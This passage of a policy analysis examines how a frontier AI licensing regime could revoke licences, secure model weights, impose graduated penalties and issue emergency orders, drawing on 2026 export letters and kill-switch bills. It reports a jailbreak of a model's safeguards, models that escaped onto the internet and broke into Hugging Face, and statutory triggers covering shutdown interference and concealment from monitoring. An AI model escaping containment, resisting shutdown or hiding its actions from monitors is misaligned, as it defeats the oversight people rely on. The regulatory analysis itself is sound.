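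The authority could prove every charge without testing the stolen model, though it would want to know what a thief could do with the model so it could warn the likely victims.

Neither AI text would handle this case well. Under the FRONTIER Act, the late report could cost the developer up to $45 million by 20 April, but no authority could suspend the developer for its misconduct. Anthropic's framework has civil penalties for failing to report an incident, yet concealing a theft is not among the four violations that allow an agency to block new models. The agency might argue that the concealment denied the evaluator adequate access, but that is an indirect ground for acting on such an obvious breach. Anthropic should add concealed incidents and missed security repairs to the four violations.

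### Who keeps the weights and who serves the customers

Revocation ends a company's permission to use its models, but the weights stay on its computers. Nuclear law lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission retake a former licensee's special nuclear material, such as enriched uranium. A pathogen laboratory that loses its authorization must immediately stop using its stocks, secure them and follow government instructions for disposing of them. An AI law would need similar rules, though seizure would be less useful for weights because the company could keep a copy.

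The law could require the company to encrypt every copy of its model weights listed in its inventory and give half of the key to an independent custodian. Inspectors would search for unlisted copies. The weights would remain encrypted until the company regained its licence, sold them to a licensed buyer or deleted them. The law must restrict who can buy the weights because a developer that has been shut down might soon go bankrupt, and the weights would be among the most valuable things its creditors could sell.

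Revocation could also make theft easier. A company without revenue would struggle to pay its security staff, who would then have reason to look for other jobs. Its security duties should therefore continue after it loses the licence, with money set aside in advance to pay for them. The Safety Light case shows why the money is needed in advance. The payments due under the company's five-year schedule totalled $492,000, less than 1% of the lowest estimate of its clean-up costs, so closing the company would have left the site almost unfunded.

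Customers need time to switch providers when a developer's licence is suspended or revoked. If a hospital uses the developer's model to summarise patient records, an overnight shutdown could disrupt its work. When a US bank loses its deposit insurance, existing deposits stay insured for between six months and two years, but new ones are not insured. A regulator could similarly let an AI developer serve existing customers for six months while barring it from accepting new ones or releasing new models. This would be unsuitable if the model itself were dangerous.

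Nuclear law goes further and lets the Commission take over a plant that the public needs, with compensation for the owner. An AI authority would find this difficult because it would have to hire engineers who understood the system and persuade cloud providers to keep supplying computing power. A rival developer could run the system more easily but would gain access to its competitor's secrets, so an independent operator chosen in advance would be better.

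### Where the staff and the research go

Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, is a useful example of what happens to employees when a firm loses its licence. After a jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing justice, the firm gave up its licences to audit public companies. Whole teams from its US workforce of about 28,000 moved to competing firms. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

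AI researchers could leave even faster, because most agreements not to work for a competitor are unenforceable in California. They would take unpublished training methods with them, so revocation would move much of the developer's ability elsewhere. The public would be safer if the researchers joined a better-run licensed company, but probably not if they joined a foreign developer outside the licensing regime.

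The authority can at least prevent the responsible managers from repeating their conduct at a rival. When regulators remove a banker from one insured bank, that person generally can't work at any other without the regulators' written consent. A similar ban for AI executives would be easy to enforce because there are so few companies, and it would leave everyone else free to work.

### Whether a regulator would dare

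The organisations in these cases were mostly small or had other work. Safety Light had about thirty employees, and the suspended laboratories at Texas A&M accounted for about 1% of the university's research spending. Even ValuJet kept flying for months after an FAA memo in February 1996 suggested making it qualify for its certificate again, and the agency grounded it only after the crash.

Large companies often get gentler treatment. In 2012 the US Justice Department chose not to prosecute the bank HSBC for failures that let drug cartels launder money, and settled for $1.9 billion. A conviction could have put the bank's American charter at risk. Revoking a frontier developer's licence would be at least as hard politically. It could remove one of about five leading companies, hurt investors and alarm officials who worry about falling behind China. Government departments might also depend on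 the developer's models. Managers who expect the authority to back down have little reason to fear revocation.

Graduated penalties solve part of this problem by giving the authority a penalty it would be willing to use. After Wells Fargo's employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve in 2018 barred the bank from growing until it improved its management. Customers kept their accounts, and the restriction lasted more than seven years. A similar order could forbid an AI developer to start any training run larger than its biggest so far. Officials could verify compliance from hardware records. Such a restriction would probably hurt an AI company more than a bank, because a developer that can't train larger models could fall behind its competitors within months.

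The law could set the penalties for missed deadlines in advance. The first missed deadline might lead to daily fines, the second to a limit on training, and the third to a suspension of all new training and releases. The head of the authority could depart from this sequence only by publishing reasons. That would make it harder to back down quietly, though a determined government could still do so.

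Harsh penalties also give companies a reason to hide mistakes. After the Texas A&M case, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) stressed the need to find and remove barriers to reporting. An AI authority should therefore punish concealment much more severely than the incident. A developer that promptly reported a theft might only have to fix the problem, while one that hid it could lose permission to train models.

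Resolution plans address the harm that closure would do to customers. Since the 2008 financial crisis, the largest American banks have had to write plans for their own orderly failure. In 2016 regulators rejected the plans of five of the eight biggest. When Wells Fargo failed to correct its plan in time, regulators temporarily restricted its expansion. The plan gave them a reason to act early, even though it was never used.

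An AI developer's plan could name the independent operator, the custodian of the weights and the customers who most need continuity. It would also need a protected fund. If running existing services and guarding the weights cost $200 million a month, the fund would need $1.2 billion to cover a six-month closure. That would be a heavy but realistic burden for a company that spends many billions a year. The authority could rehearse the plan by having the operator run part of the service for a weekend.

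Resolution plans can still fail under pressure. Credit Suisse had one in 2023, but the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to UBS because they feared that using the plan could set off a wider crisis. Graduated penalties are therefore more dependable than resolution plans. They can't entirely replace revocation, because a rich developer might otherwise accept every smaller penalty and keep breaking the rules. Lawmakers should adopt both graduated penalties and resolution plans, and require a tested plan before granting the licence, while the developer still has a strong incentive to cooperate.

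## Emergency orders against a model or developer

Most designs include an emergency power, which lets officials halt a model first and hear the developer's arguments later. Revocation and graduated penalties deal with developers that break the rules, but a government may also need to stop a model whose developer has followed them, for example because a tester has just found that customers can use it to attack power grids.

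Aviation regulators can act against an airline, as they did with ValuJet, or against a type of aircraft. In March 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX had killed 346 people, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded every 737 MAX in the United States, including those of airlines with excellent records. The grounding required evidence about the aircraft, and an emergency order against an AI model likewise usually depends on a finding about the model, such as what it can do or how easily users can bypass its safeguards.

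In June 2026 the US government caused Anthropic to withdraw two models. Congress had not granted any emergency power over AI, so officials apparently relied on export law.

### The orders and requests of 2026

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an analysis by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, this announcement started the process that led to President Trump's executive order of 2 June.

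*A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) describes section 3 of the order, under which national security agencies would build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. A developer could ask whether an unreleased model was capable enough to be covered, give the government up to 30 days' access before release, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model early. The order said that nothing in the section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

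Ten days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department telling it to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on its own staff (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

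The two sides gave different reasons for the letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that officials turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also had.

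In both accounts, somebody got past the safeguards. The accounts differ on how much harm this made possible and whether Fable was worse than its competitors. Settling that would require running the same tests on several models.

Next, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was working towards general release. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

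The restrictions on Anthropic also eased. Reddy reports that a small group of approved cyber defenders regained access to Mythos 5 first, and by November Anthropic was offering a newer Fable model to the general public. In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework the executive order had called for, but declined to publish it.

### The export-control argument

The government didn't publish the legal basis for its letter. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks Commerce most likely used the Export Administration Regulations, which cover "technology" as well as physical goods. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Commerce can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that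 normally precedes a new rule. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

Rozenshtein finds the legal argument plausible, but how plausible depends on what the letter was meant to control:

- **The weights.** These are the clearest example of technology, but customers who use a model over the internet never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to repair the very fault that worried the government.
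- **Dangerous outputs.** The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. A model's instructions for such an attack arguably qualify. If Anthropic's filters reliably block those instructions, though, there is little reason to ban every other use.
- **All access to the running model.** Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law fell short.

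Anthropic's description of the letter fits the third reading, which is legally the weakest. To defend a ban that broad, Commerce would have to show that the filters were too poor for a narrower restriction to work. The legal dispute therefore depends on the factual dispute about the jailbreak.

A company in this position has few ways to get a quick court ruling. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency action, although companies can still raise constitutional claims.

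### Whether this was licensing

The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together amount to one. It says the administration was deciding what standards new models had to meet, who could get early access and when the public could use them. It considers the framework voluntary in name only, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic.

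The administration says participation is voluntary. The executive order disclaims licensing, Sacks presents the export letter as a reluctant last resort in a single case, and OpenAI agreed to delay GPT-5.6. The September White House accord is also voluntary.

The disclaimer protects developers less than it seems to. It says only that section 3 of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing, so Commerce could still use powers it already had under other laws. The June letter contradicts the order's spirit but probably not its terms, although the think tank calls it a stark contradiction of the order. If Rozenshtein is right about the "is informed" letter, Anthropic literally needed a licence, since it could not lawfully give foreigners access without one.

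Reddy explains how a voluntary scheme can become compulsory in practice. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer must ask the government to find out whether its model is covered. Early access for trusted partners is also commercially valuable, so a developer that stays out may lose customers to one that takes part. Reddy considers whether a developer could decline and bet that nothing would happen, but thinks this unlikely after June.

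"De facto licensing" fairly describes how officials treated Anthropic and OpenAI that summer. OpenAI waited twelve days for officials to approve the general release of a finished product. But two cases in a month don't establish that every later model needed approval, and outsiders can't check because the framework is secret. The arrangement also lacked most of what makes a licence tolerable for the company that needs one, including published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal.

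### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would put the emergency power into a statute. Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk of the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage that the bill calls catastrophic. The power covers every frontier developer, including those too small for the bill's other main duties. It would work as follows:

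1. **Notice.** The Secretary warns the developer and gives it a chance to respond and to fix the problem. If the danger is too close for that, the Secretary can skip the warning but must explain why in writing.
2. **Provisional order.** The Secretary needs only a preliminary determination. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. It must state what would cause the Secretary to lift it.
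3. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
4. **Final order.** This requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary must publish it, with redactions where necessary.
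5. **Renewal.** The Secretary can renew the order for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on current facts. The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals.
6. **Court.** The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then appeal. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

The time limits are useful because an order expires if the official does nothing. If a developer asks for a hearing on day 2 and the Secretary decides on day 20, the provisional order ends on day 27 unless a final order replaces it first. The Secretary must also respond within 14 days to any request to lift an order.

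An order would be hard to avoid by changing the model, because it would cover modified versions and any later model trained substantially on the restricted model's outputs. It would also bind affiliates and buyers of the business. But the Secretary could not use section 8 to stop a dangerous model that had no connection with a frontier model and took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

A developer could be fined $10 million a day for a single continuing violation of an order. A developer that earns $27 million a day might find the fine cheaper than obeying, but the risk of prison would probably deter its executives, since anyone who wilfully breaks an order could face up to ten years.

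Court review is the weakest part. Courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. A Secretary could therefore shut down a model for 45 days, let the order lapse and never have to defend the evidence before a judge. If the order stopped all sales, the same developer would lose about $1.2 billion. The bill bars a second provisional order on the same facts, but one might be enough to ruin a product launch. The hearing offers limited protection because the Secretary or someone the Secretary appoints would conduct it.

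The bill also gives the Secretary an incentive not to publish assessment methods. Before making a finding, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods the department has published, but if it has published none, the Secretary doesn't need an assessment. Congress should require an assessment for every final order and require the department to publish its methods by a fixed date.

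Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an order made in any other way. It is doubtful that this would have prevented the June letter. Sacks spoke of a cyber weapon, which sounds like a catastrophic risk, but Commerce could describe the letter as keeping technology from foreigners and argue that section 8 didn't apply. Congress could close this gap by applying the rule to any order that withdraws a model from general use because of its capabilities, whatever reason officials give. Even then, the rule would have little effect on a request like the one to OpenAI, because officials have nothing to enforce when a company agrees.

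### Kill switches in Washington and Westminster

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced another bill on 23 July. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that, days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" incident involving two of its most advanced models. The models had gone out of control and broken into the Hugging Face platform. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) attributes the hack to GPT-5.6, which officials had cleared for general release earlier that month.

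US Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require developers to be able to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. It covers systems whose training compute would cost over $100 million to rent, offered to outsiders by companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown, after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The incidents are:

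- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring;
- loss of control, which includes pursuing a goal that nobody intended.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes the power as applying to a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text applies only after an incident, but that incident can be a loss of control that hurt no one. A coding agent that deleted the wrong files while pursuing a mistaken goal might qualify. The main protection against an excessive order would be the requirement that the response be proportionate.

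A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as refusal. The company could also appeal to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, which would let it reach a judge sooner than under the FRONTIER Act. But the order would have no expiry date, so the company would have to seek to end it. Disobeying the order could cost the company $20 million a day. The bill has not become law.

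British MPs proposed a similar power over UK data centres. UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) is a clause that the Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted with the campaign group ControlAI for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. A minister could shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in it, if they had reasonable grounds to believe that AI had contributed to a security or operational failure in an important network and that this failure posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would have to rehearse the shutdown, a sensible requirement that the American bills lack.

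| | Who decides | What must be shown | How long it lasts | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act, section 8** | Secretary of Commerce | A model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | The department; a court after a final order |
| **AI Kill Switch Act** | Secretary of Homeland Security | A listed incident has occurred | No fixed limit | The Secretary; a federal appeals court |
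| **Sobel's clause** | A UK minister | Reasonable grounds to believe AI has contributed to a dangerous network failure | No fixed limit | Parliament receives a report; the High Court can review enforcement |

The clause was before the Commons on 16 June, four days after the American letter. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that in the debate the Labour MP Chi Onwurah cited the loss of Fable 5 as a reason to worry about Britain's dependence on American technology. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones later proposed similar powers in the Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

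In September the UK government rejected a proposed "kill switch" for AI. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI*). It argued that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere. According to the BBC, quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government's opposition made the proposal unlikely to become law.

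The government's argument is strong when the model runs abroad, as most frontier models do. It is weaker in the case Sobel's clause describes, where a system in a British data centre is damaging British networks, because turning that system off would help even if copies existed elsewhere.

The UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) includes a government proposal to let ministers order operators of essential services to stop using a supplier's products on national security grounds. Because the order would bind the customer, a minister could have a foreign AI model removed from a hospital network without any power over the company that built it. Ministers could withhold their reasons and require those involved to keep the order secret. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government also tabled a clause that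 would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

### Speed and secrecy, favouritism and retaliation

Officials have good reasons to want discretion in an emergency. An attacker who learns of a jailbreak can use it the same day, and a public order that explained exactly how the safeguards failed would teach others to bypass them. Some of the evidence may come from spies. If the Secretary had to finish full testing and publish the results before acting, the order would often come too late.

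The same discretion makes it easy for officials to use an emergency order to punish a company. Before the June letter, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company raised concerns about the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. The Center for American Progress warns that officials could also do favours in secret, such as giving one political party early access to a new model before an election.

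This doesn't prove that the June order was retaliation. Officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 two weeks later, so their concern evidently extended beyond one company. The think tank also accepts that another administration might have acted against Mythos. But Anthropic lost products it was already selling, while OpenAI only had to launch one more slowly. Without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic was treated more harshly because its models were more dangerous or because its relations with the government were worse.

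Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power of this kind days before the letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) argues that compulsory testing would benefit Anthropic commercially, because the company already pays for safety work that smaller competitors would have to add. That may be true, but the June order shows that a company has little control over such a power once officials have it.

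Congress could allow speed and secrecy for the first few days of an order but not for months. Officials could act at once on confidential evidence, and a judge could examine that evidence in a closed hearing within a week. The Secretary should also have to name any other public models known to have the same dangerous ability and explain to the judge why the order does not cover them. In June, this requirement would have forced the government to answer Anthropic's point about GPT-5.5. The Center for American Progress would go further and consider letting Congress override an order.

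### Orders that rest on events

An emergency order based on an event would leave officials less room to favour or punish a company, because a theft or an escape from a closed network is easier to prove than a prediction of catastrophe. The FAA set an encouraging precedent when it grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, long before investigators had finished explaining the cause. The agency took another twenty months to lift the order because it first had to confirm that Boeing's changes had made the aircraft safe.

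Several events could justify an immediate stop to some of a developer's work, though each leaves a question about the model unanswered.

| Event | What officials could stop at once | What the event alone doesn't establish |
|---|---|---|
| **Theft of weights** | Outside connections to the systems that hold the remaining weights | What the thief can do with the model |
| **A model gets online without permission** | That model and training runs with the same network fault | Whether it would cause harm, or escape again after repairs |
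| **A model keeps running after a halt order** | The computers it runs on | Whether the cause was a software fault or resistance by the model |
| **A tester gets past the safeguards** | The affected feature or accounts | Whether the result is more dangerous than what other models offer |

Theft of a model calls for a different order from other incidents, one that secures what the thief hasn't yet taken. Shutting down the developer's public service would not disable the stolen copy, and it could deprive hospitals and security teams of a tool they need to defend themselves. The AI Kill Switch Act would not allow an order to secure what remains, because its covered incidents do not include theft by people.

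OpenAI's loss of containment in September shows how much the trigger for an emergency order matters. If the company had refused to pause its models, the Secretary of Homeland Security could probably have treated the incident as a loss of control under the AI Kill Switch Act, although the bill is unclear about models that outsiders can't use. Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have had to find an imminent risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, when the model had so far only gained access to the internet.

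The FRONTIER Act already defines reportable incidents, including stolen weights and loss of control, and Congress could make these a separate trigger for emergency orders. After a confirmed incident, officials might be allowed to freeze the affected systems for seven days without any finding about catastrophic risk. To continue the freeze, they would have to show either that the developer had not repaired the fault or that the model was too dangerous to restart. An auditor could establish that the fault remained by repeating the attack, but showing that the model was too dangerous would require an evaluation.

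An event trigger works only if officials hear about the event. The AI Kill Switch Act gives developers 15 days to report an incident, which is far too long for a power meant for immediate use. The freeze should be short for developers that report promptly, so it doesn't discourage reporting.

Some dangers cause no incident until it is too late to prevent harm. Suppose evaluators discover that a model on sale can guide an amateur through making a deadly virus, but nobody has tried it yet, and the developer has lost no weights and still fully controls the model. Officials who wanted to stop sales that day would have to base their order on the evaluators' results.

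## How far the regime can do without model evaluations

An emergency order usually depends on an evaluation of the model. Most other parts of a licensing regime depend less on evaluations, some hardly at all.

### Each part of the regime

| Part of the regime | Judgement about a model | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage trigger** | Unnecessary | Accounts and hardware records show which companies fall under the rules. Testing a sample of models would help legislators choose the thresholds. |
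| **Entry conditions** | Unnecessary | Inspectors can examine an applicant's security, owners, senior officers and closure plan before it has trained anything. |
| **Continuing duties** | Helpful | Records show whether the developer performs its duties. Evaluations help to decide how strict those duties should be. |
| **Checking compliance** | Helpful | An auditor can compare the developer's conduct with its safety framework, but may need test results if the framework sets a capability threshold. |
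| **Checking adequacy** | Unavoidable | Whether safeguards are good enough depends on how dangerous the model would be without them. |
| **Suspension or revocation for misconduct** | Unnecessary | Dated records can prove most of the grounds. A false claim about a model's abilities is the main exception. |
| **Emergency order** | Unavoidable | A theft or an escape can justify a short freeze, but a longer order needs a finding that the model is dangerous. |

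A legislature could build a working licence from ordinary compliance audits and the requirements that involve no judgement about a model. The authority could identify the right companies, turn away careless applicants and exclude developers that lie, but it could do very little about a dangerous model from an honest and careful developer.

### A careful company with a dangerous model

Suppose a licensed developer requires two people to approve every copy of its weights, logs everything its internal agents do, and has a chief risk officer who reports to the board. It then releases a model that gives reliable help with making a virus once customers connect it to software for planning laboratory work. Nobody at the company has lied, hidden anything or missed a reporting deadline, so even a month-long inspection could find nothing wrong, and none of the conduct-based grounds for revocation applies.

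The developer could have reached this point in several ways. It may never have tested the model's knowledge of biology because no rule required it to. It may have tested the model without the laboratory software and recorded a low score. Or it may have run a good test, found the danger, published the result and released the model anyway because it thought the benefits were greater. If the licence were based purely on conduct, the developer would keep it in every case, even when it knew about the danger.

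Lawmakers could accept this gap, require developers to test their models honestly, or have an outside assessor judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

| | Never tested | Tested and missed the danger | Found the danger and released anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accept the gap** | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| **Require honest testing** | Breach | No breach | No breach, unless the law treats a reported danger as a ground for action |
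| **Have an assessor judge adequacy** | The assessor should demand a test | The assessor finds the danger only with a better test | The assessor can reject the developer's judgement |

The case for accepting the gap is that company duties still make harm less likely, because a well-run developer should notice misuse sooner, repair its safeguards faster and warn the authorities. Bank supervisors also accept that a well-run bank can fail, but deposit insurance can repay its customers, and nobody can repay the victims of an epidemic in the same way. Accepting the gap therefore makes sense only if rules about a company's procedures prevent a great deal of harm.

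### Whether rules about process reduce harm

A regulator can tell a company which equipment or methods to use, limit the harm it causes, or require it to plan how it will control its own risks. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) takes its name from the third approach and argues that it suits industries where regulators can't easily measure the harm, and where companies differ from one another or their technology changes quickly. Frontier AI fits this description fairly well. There are few developers, but their methods change within months, and nobody can measure a model's danger as directly as an inspector measures smoke from a chimney.

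Food safety provides some encouraging evidence. In the late 1990s, American regulators began requiring meat and seafood processors to identify the points where contamination could occur, set a limit for each and plan what to do if they exceeded it. Salmonella then became roughly 10 to 60% less common in the meat that the Department of Agriculture sampled, depending on the product. The combined incidence of seven bacterial infections that the government tracks fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these comparisons don't control for other causes.

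Regulators knew from laboratory tests that Salmonella had declined. The department set limits on Salmonella alongside the planning rules, so a plant with excellent paperwork could still fail if its meat exceeded the limits. For frontier AI, the equivalent test would be a model evaluation.

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) has a stronger comparison. In the 1990s, 14 US states required plants that used toxic chemicals to review their processes and set their own goals for reducing risk. Using several years of data on just over 31,000 plants, Bennear found that plants under the rules reduced their toxic releases more than other plants did and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. Later summaries of the study put the additional reduction at roughly 30%.

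The data came from the plants' own reports, which can mislead. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller, 2004), a progress report on the project that produced Bennear's study, found that reporting thresholds might explain up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. A plant whose use of a chemical falls just below the threshold can stop reporting its releases, which then disappear from the data even if they have hardly changed.

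Coglianese and Nash concluded in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies deserve more use but are unlikely to be reliable enough to become the main form of environmental protection. The case for relying on them is even weaker for catastrophes, because regulators can't easily tell whether the rules are working. Suppose company duties cut the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The chance of ten years without one would rise from about 82% to 90%, so ten years without a catastrophe would be likely with or without the duties.

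### Two failures of oversight

Process rules can fail when nobody checks the quality of a company's plan. In 2000 and 2001, the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations in 44, of which 42 had not fully analysed their hazards. The sample was less than 1% of the plants the department inspected and may not have been typical. Government inspectors already worked in every plant, but Coglianese and Lazer explain that these inspectors lacked the expertise to judge a plant's plan and could check only whether the plant followed it. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said that reviewing every plan might take up to five more years.

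The Boeing 737 MAX is a deadlier example. The Federal Aviation Administration had authorised Boeing employees to approve much of the aircraft's design on its behalf. During development, Boeing greatly increased the power of MCAS, a flight-control program that could push the aircraft's nose down, but let it act on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings activated the program before both fatal crashes. An international panel of aviation regulators later found that the agency had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

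Boeing does not fit the hard case of an honest company, since it admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A licence that prohibited false statements would have covered that deception, but it would not have given officials the knowledge to recognise a poor safety analysis.

This evidence is good enough to justify imposing duties on companies, which probably reduce harm and work better when someone competent examines the companies' plans. But it doesn't justify doing without model evaluations, because the best results come from fields where regulators could count the harm and correct their rules. An AI regulator might not have the chance to do that before the first disaster.

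### Requiring developers to test honestly

Lawmakers could instead require developers to evaluate their models, and punish them only for skipping a test or misreporting the result. American state law is already close to this, because large developers must follow their own frameworks for assessing risk and publish summaries of the results. Anthropic proposes requiring tests in all four of its risk categories, with penalties for skipping them that rise with repeated violations and with the developer's worldwide revenue.

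Officials can compare a developer's test logs with its published report without judging for themselves how dangerous the model is. This would catch a developer that never tested its model's knowledge of biology, but not one that tested it without laboratory software and reported the result truthfully.

A regulator could reduce this problem by setting conditions for the tests. For example, it could require developers to:

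- test a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests;
- give it the tools that customers will be able to connect;
- allow a minimum number of attempts at each task;
- have outside specialists review the results.

An auditor could check all of these from records. They wouldn't guarantee a good test, but the second would probably have exposed the danger in the June model.

The penalty for skipping a test has to be large because developers have a reason not to look. Coglianese and Lazer analyse this problem as a pair of decisions: whether a company studies a risk, and whether it acts on what it finds. Suppose a thorough evaluation costs $10 million and has a 10% chance of revealing a danger that would cost $500 million to fix. If the law only makes developers fix the dangers they find, the expected cost of looking is:

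$10 million + (10% × $500 million) = $60 million

Skipping the test costs the developer nothing, unless it counts the harm that testing might prevent. The expected penalty for skipping would have to exceed $60 million to change the developer's decision. At the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day, a violation would have to last more than 60 days, or 120 if the developer had only a 50% chance of getting caught. Coglianese and Lazer think regulators usually need to make companies both study a risk and act on their findings, since companies forced to act on their findings may stop studying the risk.

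The regime needs a further rule to stop a developer from releasing a model it has found to be dangerous, like the one in Anthropic's proposal that lets an agency act on the developer's own finding of significant risk. Officials could then block the June model without testing it themselves. But the rule would give developers more to lose from an honest finding, so it would work only alongside heavy penalties for skipping or weakening tests.

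### Letting an assessor judge what is adequate

Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, licensed assessors would judge the safeguards of the largest developers. The bill requires assessors to weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, which means estimating what the model can do, how likely people are to misuse it and how often the safeguards fail.

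The assessor would also have to compare the model with other sources of information. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that the public can already get in a similar form, provided the source isn't another general-purpose AI model. The developer of the June model could therefore defend it by showing that the same instructions were in a textbook, but not by showing that a competitor's chatbot gave them too.

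Officials would need to understand evaluations before the first assessment began. To license an assessor, the Under Secretary would have to find every element of its plan adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach the acceptable level. If this requirement is taken literally, hardly anyone could honestly make that finding today. Expert panels could advise on particular risks, but they would face the same shortage of proven methods. Anthropic acknowledges that no mature group of independent evaluators exists yet.

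ARI says that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. The FRONTIER Act comes close but sets no specific fine for a developer whose safeguards an assessor finds inadequate. ARI would require models to pass a substantive evaluation before release, with the government providing independent checks until there are enough qualified private assessors. This would close the gap more completely than honest testing alone, but its effectiveness would depend heavily on the quality of the evaluations.

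Researchers disagree about whether an outsider can judge adequacy at all. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators can, and recommend starting with broad principles and close oversight, then adding specific rules as knowledge improves. But Coglianese and Lazer argue that the conditions that make it hard to set rules on methods or results can also make it hard to recognise good management.

Both views may be partly right, because spotting a bad practice is often easier than defining a good one. An assessor could confidently reject a biology test that left out the laboratory software, even if it couldn't confirm that a better test was sufficient.

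A narrower question would therefore suit assessors better than the bill's comparison of benefits and risks. For each dangerous ability on an official list, the assessor could ask whether the developer has good evidence that the model lacks it. Without that evidence, the developer would have to apply the safeguards for a model that has the ability. The assessor would still need to understand evaluations, but it wouldn't have to value a model's benefits or estimate a precise probability of catastrophe.

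### How reliable the tests are now

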